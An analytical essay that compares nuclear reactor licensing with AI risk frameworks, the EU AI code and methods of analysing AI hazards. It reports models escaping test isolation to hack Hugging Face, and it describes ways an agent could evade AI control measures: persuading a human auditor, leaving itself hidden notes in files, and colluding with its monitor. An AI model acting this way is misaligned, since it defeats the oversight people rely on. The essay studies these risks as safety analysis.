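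The package would also let applicants depart from any of the general design criteria by giving their reasons in the application, without a separate exemption. They could propose alternatives to many of the numerical limits in Parts 50 and 52 as well. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported this because applicants would still have to maintain defense in depth and adequate safety margins.

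### The advisory committee's objections

The committee called the overall approach to event thresholds "viable" and welcomed the discipline they would bring to frequency estimates. It also warned that the NRC had written so much so quickly that parts of the package might contradict each other, and urged NRC staff to look for such problems before finalizing the rule.

It had already found one in the definitions. DG-1454 and the Licensing Modernization Project, the method used for the Long Mott reactors, both sort events by frequency, but in different ways:

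| | DG-1454 | Licensing Modernization Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the analyst counts | Initiating events | Whole event sequences |
| Unit | Reactor-year | Plant-year |
| Design-basis events | 1 in 10,000 or more often, including anticipated occurrences | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Lowest frequency normally considered | 1 in a million | 5 in 10 million |

The difference in units alone could change how an accident is classified. Suppose a plant has four reactors, each of which has a certain kind of leak once in 20,000 years. Under DG-1454, the leak is beyond the design basis. The other method counts leaks across the whole plant, which has one every 5,000 years, so a leak after which the safety systems work as intended is a design-basis event. An applicant can use either method under Part 50, so two companies could use the same term for different sets of accidents. The committee also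 noted that Part 50 would still not define "design-basis accident," although the term appears in it repeatedly.

The committee's second concern was that DG-1454 sorts events only by frequency. It suggested adding limits on the consequences in each category, as the Licensing Modernization Project does. Without those limits, an event that happens once in 9,000 reactor-years and releases almost no radioactivity gets the strictest analysis, while one that happens once in 11,000 and could release a lot gets a more lenient one. The required checks for cliff edges and safety margins would partly make up for this, but they leave more to judgment than a dose target does.

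The most serious objection from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was that DG-1454 treats compliance with Part 50 or 52 as enough to ensure defense in depth. The committee agreed that this is true for large water-cooled reactors, for which the NRC wrote Part 50. But the agency added its rules on blackouts and failed scrams after decades of experience with those reactors, and a plant cooled by molten salt or liquid metal may have quite different weaknesses. Applicants who use the Licensing Modernization Project have to assess defense in depth separately, but those who apply under Part 50 without the project's method might not, even if their reactor is just as new.

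## Named risks in the EU code and company safety frameworks

AI developers and regulators choose which risks to cover mainly by how bad the harm could be. They cannot sort risks by frequency, the way the NRC proposes to sort reactor events, because nobody can estimate how often an AI model will cause a catastrophe. The closest legal counterpart to a reactor's accident list comes from the European Union, whose AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models.

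The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Like the NRC's review plan, the code is not binding, and a company may comply by other means. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting said they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

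### Four risks and a duty to look for others

Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offense:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
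- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, and concentration of power. The company must consider past incidents and near misses in this search. It then keeps only the risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale. The first condition makes it easy for the company to drop a risk by arguing that weaker models cause the same harm.

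For each risk that remains, the company works through these steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
2. It tests the model, including open-ended tests for unexpected behavior, and gathers outside evidence such as incident records.
3. It models the paths to harm and estimates their probability and severity. A label such as "moderate" is enough.
4. It compares the result with its own acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or attackers get around the safeguards.
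5. It proceeds only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

For the four specified risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. Each company chooses its own tiers, whereas for a pipe break the NRC sets the limits and the applicant has to show that the plant meets them.

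In other ways the code is more demanding than the older reactor rules. A company must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. The NRC's original list of accidents hardly changed in 40 years, but the code requires a company to reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it.

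### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. The code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

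The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response.

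*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. A reactor applicant also makes its own case, but it cannot operate the plant until the NRC has reviewed that case and issued a license. Under the code, a developer reports to the AI Office before releasing a model but does not have to wait for approval.

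### Three company lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had risk frameworks before the EU code existed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main named risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons and AI that automates research | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
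| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability | Capability levels, less central since February 2026 | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
| What follows | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Risk reports, with external review | Mitigations, then a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

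OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that can, for example, automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

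On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. By August 18, it was rewriting its safety framework and had new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and announced stronger safeguards for its release.

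Preparing for a threshold that a model might have crossed is cautious, like the NRC's proposal to classify events by the upper bound on their frequency. But OpenAI seems to have decided what a Critical model required only once it had one. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote its first emergency cooling limits under similar pressure.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Its first policy, from 2023, matched capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a level, and that a single company would struggle to meet the highest requirements. The current *Responsible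 Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) consists largely of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for risk reports.

This change may make Anthropic's judgments more honest, because a report can describe doubt that a threshold leaves out. It also makes the policy harder to enforce, because an outsider can check whether a company paused after crossing a threshold much more easily than they can show that a long report reached the wrong conclusion.

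In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The NRC does not relax one plant's fuel temperature limits because another owner has built an unsafe reactor.

### The risk that left one list and joined two others

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category because persuasion did not fit the new criteria. The company planned to address it through rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations into influence operations. The last of the five criteria may be the hardest for persuasion to meet, since a campaign usually changes opinions gradually and its opponents can respond.

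Three months later, the EU code named harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. Google DeepMind added it to its safety framework in September 2025. Its new threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for EU and California law. The framework has a table of three tiers for each of the other named risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

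This argument has some merit, because testers can measure how persuasive a model's messages are, but the effect of a campaign also depends on who sends them and how many people see them. However, monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and the code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, including manipulation. OpenAI's public framework is a summary, so the company may have given the AI Office more detail, but the published version does not show that the company meets this requirement.

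In April 2025, OpenAI also split a broad category called model autonomy and kept only one part of it, self-improvement, among the risks it tracks most closely. Autonomous replication, in which a model survives and acquires resources on its own, became a subject for research, as did nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI said that self-improvement was a distinct risk with its own tests, while the ways replication could cause harm were not yet well enough understood.

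Google DeepMind narrowed its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest controls (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added lower tracked levels, so the framework again covers some capabilities below the critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, notes that the April version was the only one the company released without a press release.

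### A pipe break and a biological weapon

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is one of the more precise entries on any of these lists. It is still much less precise than the reactor analysis of a large pipe break:

| | Large pipe break | Help with a known biological or chemical weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating event | The largest coolant pipe breaks, with further calculations for other sizes and locations | A person with a basic technical background tries to make the weapon using the model |
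| Assumed conditions | 102 percent power, no power from the grid, worst single failure | The person could otherwise use any tool available in 2021, but the threshold sets no time, budget or number of attempts |
| Acceptance limit | Cladding stays at or below 2,200°F, plus four other limits | The help is not "meaningful," or safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Calculation method | Appendix K, or a realistic model with its uncertainty | Capability tests and expert judgment |
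| Who decides | The NRC | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |

The 2021 baseline is a good feature because if OpenAI compared each model with the best tools available at the time, every new model might seem to add only a little risk, even if the total risk became very dangerous.

A developer could specify the assumed conditions more fully, as the EU code already does for thieves who try to steal a model. Among other attackers, a company must protect against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no prior access to the company. The NRC has a similar concept for attacks on nuclear plants, the "design-basis threat." If someone described a would-be bioterrorist in the same detail, every company could test its safeguards against the same assumed attacker.

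Setting an acceptance limit is harder. In a hypothetical trial, 50 novices use 2021 tools to attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, and 50 others use the same tools plus the model. Five people in the first group finish, and ten in the second. The model may have doubled the success rate, but even if it made no difference, the second group would lead by at least this much about one time in eight by chance. If the doubling is real, OpenAI still has to decide whether it is "meaningful," because the threshold contains no number.

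A conservative reactor calculation should overstate the damage, but a capability test can easily understate what a model can do, because testers may not find the best way to use the model and it may perform worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's framework for regulators therefore treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Developers also know of no limit on what users might get out of a model with better tools after its release that is comparable to the diameter of a reactor's largest pipe.

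Capability thresholds, like the assumed radioactive release, have the advantage of not depending on the cause of harm. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon is safe in that respect whether the user is a terrorist, a disturbed student, or a type of attacker nobody has considered. This advantage is lost once the model crosses the threshold, because the company then relies on safeguards, and it matters how someone might try to get around them.

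### Suicides, delusions and an escaped test

On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented its chatbot, ChatGPT, as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet tested the claims.

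Even if the allegations are true, such harms could easily fall outside OpenAI's lists. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The framework for regulators has a much lower threshold that includes risks of more than 50 deaths, but only from "a single incident." If a chatbot with a billion users contributed to the suicide of one in every ten million, 100 people would die each year without any incident killing more than one.

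A list of catastrophes can reasonably leave out many small harms. The NRC's accident analysis also leaves out the small radioactive releases from a plant's normal operation, but separate regulations limit the resulting dose to the public to 0.1 rem a year. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms below the "severe" level, but its public thresholds do not apply to that work, so outsiders have less to check it against.

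These harms were foreseeable at least by July 2025, when the EU code listed public mental health among the risks that companies should consider. The code is weaker evidence that earlier harms were foreseeable. But OpenAI deliberately set its "severe harm" bar to exclude smaller-scale harms, so a better search for hazards would not by itself have put these harms on OpenAI's list.

Reactor regulators also deliberately leave some accidents out of the design basis. They left out rupture of the reactor vessel, for example, and relied instead on strict manufacturing and inspection rules. Leaving a risk off a list is easier to defend when the alternative protection is this specific and a regulator can inspect it.

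The other case is an accident during testing. In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had been undergoing internal cybersecurity tests, with safeguards reduced so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

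OpenAI's 2025 framework listed this hazard. Its cybersecurity entry warned that a capable, autonomous model might bypass the company's isolation and monitoring. As with the tsunami at Fukushima, the hazard was known but the protection against it failed. This is an edge case because the company was testing for one listed risk, cyberattacks, when it ran into another, loss of control, and because the break-in did far less damage than the catastrophes OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

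### How long the list should be

OpenAI keeps its list short mainly so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. Each entry also needs a threat model, tests, thresholds and safeguards, so adding dozens more could lead to dozens of superficial tests. The NRC had a similar problem after Three Mile Island, when some of the many actions it required did little for safety.

A short list is also easier to enforce. A regulator can ask whether a company tested for cyber capabilities and what it did about the result. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a general duty to consider harm to society.

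People may mistake the list for a complete account of what could go wrong. A model that stays below every threshold has passed tests for a few kinds of catastrophe, but a customer or a journalist might conclude that it is safe. OpenAI's criteria for including a risk add to this problem by requiring a plausible path to harm and a way to measure the capability. These are sensible conditions for running a test, but they exclude dangers that nobody yet understands well enough to measure. OpenAI's research categories partly offset this exclusion, though most do not yet have thresholds that trigger safeguards.

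The EU code's combination of a short list and a wider search is better than either alone. Because the code names four risks, no signatory can ignore the gravest dangers known in 2025, and the search can pick up others. But the company doing the search has a commercial reason to find nothing. The code does require the company to describe its search in its report to the AI Office, which can at least question a search that found no further risks.

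## Systematic searches for AI hazards, and the dispute over whether they can be listed

The EU code tells developers to look for risks beyond the four it names. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method of finding hazards. Researchers have adapted two such methods from other industries to AI. One traces how people and machines could lose control of a system, and the other estimates the probability of different paths to harm. Some safety engineers object that no one can find a model's hazards without knowing what people will use it for.

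### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in a 2018 handbook, and engineers use it for aircraft, cars and railways. Three Mile Island is a good illustration because the emergency pumps worked and the operators turned them down. An analysis of that plant could go like this:

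1. List the losses, or outcomes that people will not accept. One is radiation injury to the public.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One is that water no longer covers the core. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: water must always cover the core.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they get. The operators could reduce the emergency injection, and they judged how much water the reactor had from the level in the pressurizer.
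4. Look for unsafe control actions. Each command could lead to a hazard because nobody gives it, because someone gives it, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Reducing the injection is unsafe when the reactor is losing water.
5. Write causal scenarios that explain why someone might do this. The operators might think that a full pressurizer means a covered core, and no instrument shows the level in the reactor vessel.

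This analysis doesn't include a stuck relief valve. Reducing the injection is dangerous wherever the water is escaping, so the analyst doesn't have to guess where the leak is. The right scenario is much easier to write after the accident, and an analyst in 1978 would still have had to realize that the pressurizer could fill while the reactor was losing water. But at the fourth step, they would have had to ask when it was dangerous to reduce the injection, a question missing from the licensing analysis.

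### An agent that might steal code

Mylius applied STPA to *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "AI control" means safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

In the scenario, an AI company uses a model as an agent to run experiments on confidential code. The agent can browse the web and edit files, and the danger is that it will send the code outside the company. A weaker model that the company trusts and a second copy of the agent both check the agent's work, and a human auditor examines suspicious cases. Software resets the agent's memory so that it cannot build up a plan over several tasks.

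Mylius followed four unsafe control actions to possible causes:

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen |
| --- | --- |
| The safeguards team delays shutting the agent down after an attempted theft | The company wants to finish urgent research, and security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers |
| The memory reset does not work | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the reset succeeded |
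| The auditor approves malicious code | The agent can address the auditor directly and talks them into it |
| The agent stores information in files between tasks | It makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, and the automatic code review misses the pattern |

In the last case, no component has to fail. The agent can leave notes for itself even if the memory reset works and it stays within its permissions. The system could easily pass separate tests of the reset and the file permissions. The delayed shutdown is a different problem, because no test of the model would show who has authority inside the company.

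Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, so these gaps do not show carelessness. Mylius plausibly argues that addressing them would strengthen the safety case, but the study is weak evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. It examined only one of six losses, one of 18 hazards, and four unsafe control actions chosen as illustrations, all for a hypothetical deployment. It did not test whether experts would have found the same causes without STPA, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. Because STPA is qualitative, the study also does not estimate how likely any scenario is.

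The evidence from ordinary software is better. In a Google pilot that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and if Google had known about them in advance, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

A more basic limit is that STPA is systematic only once the analyst has a list of losses and hazards. Its later steps will not find a loss that is missing from the list. Mylius took the 18 hazards from an assumed threat model, a description of who or what might cause harm and how. All six losses are to the company, such as stolen intellectual property, damage to its reputation and fines. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security.

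### Scoring the paths to harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to make the search for hazards itself more systematic. They accept that nobody can enumerate every way AI could cause harm. Instead, assessors work through a classification of the system's properties, which has four main categories:

- **capabilities:** what the model can do, such as planning
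- **domain knowledge:** what it knows about, such as biochemistry
- **affordances:** what it can reach or use, such as the internet
- **impact domains:** where the harm would occur, whether to individuals, society or the natural world

Each category divides into finer ones, down to examples of individual hazards, and assessors add others that fit the system. They take one property at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system while the other properties stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from things the model does well, such as finding security flaws, as well as from its mistakes.

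Assessors can also examine pairs of properties. For example, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous in a model that has privileged access to a company's network. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since forty properties make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using threats that people have already thought of, which brings back some of the selectiveness they wanted to avoid.

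The assessor then traces each path from a property of the model to the final harm and estimates the chance of each step. In a simple case,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three chances are 50 percent, 10 percent and one in 1,000, the result is one in 20,000. The assessor puts this in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from at least one in 10 down to less than one in a trillion. Severity has six bands, and a table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that remains.

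### Why a filter is not like a pump

The multiplication is the same as in a reactor's risk model, but the inputs are less reliable. A reactor analyst who assumes that a pump fails on one demand in 100 can base that figure on the failure records of many similar pumps, and the next pump will probably behave much like them.

Wisakanto and colleagues give an example in which testers acting as attackers get past a safety filter 30 percent of the time. They treat this result as partial evidence for one step on a path to misuse, to be weighed with the test conditions. It should not be read as a failure rate. An attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker can also share a working prompt with others, whose chance of success may then be close to 100 percent. If the developer fixes the weakness, the 30 percent figure will be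 too high.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that reliability engineers developed many of their techniques for random hardware failures, whose rates they can measure, whereas software failures are systematic. A software flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, until someone changes the design. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Hardware can also fail systematically, as it did at Salem, where poor maintenance made both breakers fail. But reactor analysts can at least start from records of many ordinary failures.

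Uncertainty also multiplies along the path. If the estimate for each of three steps spans a factor of 10, their product spans a factor of 1,000. Reactor analysts have the same problem with very large pipe breaks, but for AI it can affect every step.

The tool's main report could also mislead, because it shows the highest risk level for each group of properties rather than adding up the scenarios. Fifty moderate risks therefore look the same as one, although together they could be a serious danger. A careful reader could notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

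The tool was still in initial user testing in 2025. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee safety, and that its examples may make assessors less likely to think of unusual risks. It is probably more useful for recording the assumptions behind a judgment than for producing a number to compare with a limit. A reviewer who disagrees with "one in 20,000" can see which of the three steps they disagree with.

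### No fixed operating conditions

Reactor designers know the conditions in which the plant will run, including its power, its pressure and the hazards of its site. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no comparable description of their operating conditions, and that evaluating their risks without one is "intractable". There are too many possible uses, each with its own ways of causing harm.

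She draws a comparison with self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an "operational design domain," the conditions in which the car should behave properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each intended use of a model, which would describe the application, the people involved, the interfaces and the assets at risk. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records could list many of the hazards this way, because it knows who will read the summaries and what they will do with them.

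Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) extend the argument to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They say that tests of general capabilities do not identify hazards in the engineering sense, because a hazard depends on where and how people use the system. They also object that AI companies have misused the term "safety case." In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the safety case shows that the system meets that limit. For example, an industrial safety function at the strictest standard level must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such number for an assessor to check.

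This is a good reason not to treat a capability score as proof that a model is fit for a hospital or a weapon, but a less convincing reason to ignore capabilities. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will not declare that use, so a risk assessment based on intended uses would miss it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) separates the two problems. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in a known setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, including whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Khlaaf's proposal is strong on downstream hazards but weaker on upstream ones, which are not tied to any single use.

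### Who decides what counts as a hazard

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify, or who should decide. Their example is a model that learns a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended. Some safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It would be odd if the wrong goal counted as a hazard only when it could cause that much harm.

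However, they think that established methods of analyzing hazards can carry over to AI. Their example safety case covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For weapons, a developer that recognizes it cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and then name someone who accepts the remaining risk. The paper therefore supports Khlaaf's view that the list is unsettled, but not the stronger claim that nobody can make one.

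Feakins and colleagues also criticize safety cases that rely on tests just before release. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by whether it crashed in testing. On this view, a developer should look for hazards before training, when it can still change the data or the design, and keep looking until it retires the model.

They point out a problem with scoring the worst hazards. If a model has any chance of causing human extinction, and assessors treat extinction as infinitely severe, then probability times severity is infinite however small the probability, so the score cannot distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. They propose using a principle from British safety law that requires those responsible to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This avoids the infinity, but someone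 still has to judge what the further reduction is worth.

### Limiting the setting, the access or the loss

An assessor does not need to list every event if something limits what the events can do. Khlaaf's proposal limits the setting. Mylius's analysis was manageable because its setting was also limited. It covered one agent in one company, with a known set of people and programs giving commands.

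A developer can also limit a model's access. A model with permission to read a database but not change it cannot delete records, whether by mistake, for a malicious user or in pursuit of its own goal. Similarly, the amount of radioactive material in a reactor core limits how severe an accident can be. But engineers have to enforce permissions, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first got around the controls meant to isolate them.

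A search that starts from types of loss most closely resembles how the NRC groups accidents by their effect on the plant. If an agent that buys supplies for a company can spend at most $10,000 a day, that is the most the company can lose in a day, whether the cause is fraud, confusion or manipulation by a seller. But the limit has to apply to all copies of the agent together, because if 5,000 copies have the same weakness and one seller finds it, the companies could lose $50 million in a day.

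These answers work well for a model with a bounded job, but less well for a public chatbot, whose developer does not control what people do with its output. Reactor engineers can group accidents into a few families because there are a limited number of ways to overheat fuel or let radioactive material escape. Nobody has a similar account of all the ways to harm a society. A complete list of losses could include "damage to public trust," but that entry gives an engineer little to calculate and has no obvious maximum.

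### Specifying the attacker

A developer that cannot limit how people use a model can still specify what kind of attacker its safeguards must withstand. The NRC does this for nuclear plants with the design-basis threat. Section 73.1 of its regulations describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may work in several teams, and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Further details are secret. Plant guards regularly practice against mock attackers.

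The regulation specifies the attackers' means but not their plan, so nobody has to list every route into the plant. The EU code already takes this approach to model theft. For biological misuse, a regulator could specify a person with a biology degree, $10,000, six months and 50 user accounts, then give a team of testers the same resources and let them try anything.

This works fairly well against misuse that adapts, because the testers can adapt too. But attackers at a nuclear plant have to be there in person and may well die, while people can try to misuse a chatbot thousands of times with little risk. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 3,000 independent attempts will succeed. The specification would therefore need to include the number of attempts. It should also treat people who share their methods online as one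 large attacker, since a novice may only have to copy what an expert has found.

If the model changes after approval, the specification remains valid but the test results may not. The developer would have to repeat the tests after any update that could open a new way around the safeguards.

Rising capability is harder to deal with, because attackers can use AI too. The attacking ability that a specification describes as ten professionals today may be available to one person with several good AI agents in two years. If the danger is that the model itself will attack, every new model is a new attacker. AI control already has a version of the design-basis threat for this case, in which a team designs attacks on the model's behalf. The team's results are reassuring only if its attacks are at least as good as the model's own would be.

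Specifying an attacker also limits what the owner must prepare for. The NRC chose a threat that it thought a private security force could reasonably be expected to defeat. When it revised the rule in 2007, it left out deliberate crashes of large aircraft and relied on the government and other measures to deal with them. This division of work is sensible, but a plant that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker.

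A regulator could also weaken protection without changing its description of the attackers, by requiring defenders to prevent less. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long argued for stronger security, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to stop some attacks that could severely damage a reactor and release more radioactivity than Three Mile Island did. It says owners could also replace their armed response forces with local police.

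### Limiting what the model can do

A limit on capability protects against an attack whoever the attacker is, because a model that cannot plan a long cyberattack for a user also cannot plan one for its own purposes. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors use this kind of "inability" to justify a low likelihood estimate.

The safety case that Mylius examined relies on the same argument. The company lets the weaker model check the agent's work because it assumes this model cannot scheme. If the assumption is wrong, the agent and its monitor could work together.

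The weakness of this argument is that nobody can calculate a model's capabilities the way a physicist calculates how much radioactive material is in a reactor core. Tests establish only a lower bound on those capabilities, as Wisakanto and colleagues also point out.

Developers could also set a capability limit deliberately, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They would need a yardstick. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

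1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. An advantage of perplexity is that any developer can compute it, unlike the "meaningful" help in OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons.

But perplexity alone would be a poor measure of danger. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep making its model more dangerous. Companies would also have an unusual incentive to make their models look worse than they are, and training a model to hold conversations can already worsen its predictions of ordinary text while making it more useful.

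A real capability limit is a very strong defense against adaptive misuse, because no prompt can extract an ability the model lacks. The main gap is that people can combine models. Someone could use one model to break a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and give those pieces to other models, so limiting each model separately does not limit what they can do together.

Changes after approval are a bigger problem. Users can give a model new tools, more time to work on a task or, if they have a copy of it, further training. A perplexity score measured before release would not reflect these changes. A reactor owner who wants to run at higher power needs the NRC's approval first, but a model can become more capable because someone else has written a better program for using it. The limit would need a margin for such improvements.

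A narrower limit would sacrifice less. Feakins and colleagues mention the option of changing a model's training to limit its ability to help with weapons. A developer could do this by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. In the classification Wisakanto and colleagues use, this restricts the model's domain knowledge and leaves its general capabilities mostly alone. But a model with internet access might find the missing information online.

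A limit is supposed to prevent capability from rising, but a model that happens to be too weak to be dangerous gives only temporary protection. In an example with invented numbers, a model can complete projects one-eighth as long as a dangerous attack would require, and that length doubles with new models every four months. The safety argument then holds for a year, or for eight months if the tests missed half of what the model could do.

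A deliberate limit on the models' capabilities would replace that deadline with a decision about when to go further, because developers would have to stop at the limit until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Once they raised the limit, the models' weakness would protect people less, so the safeguards would have to protect them more.

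## Whether AI safeguards can be tested against a single failure

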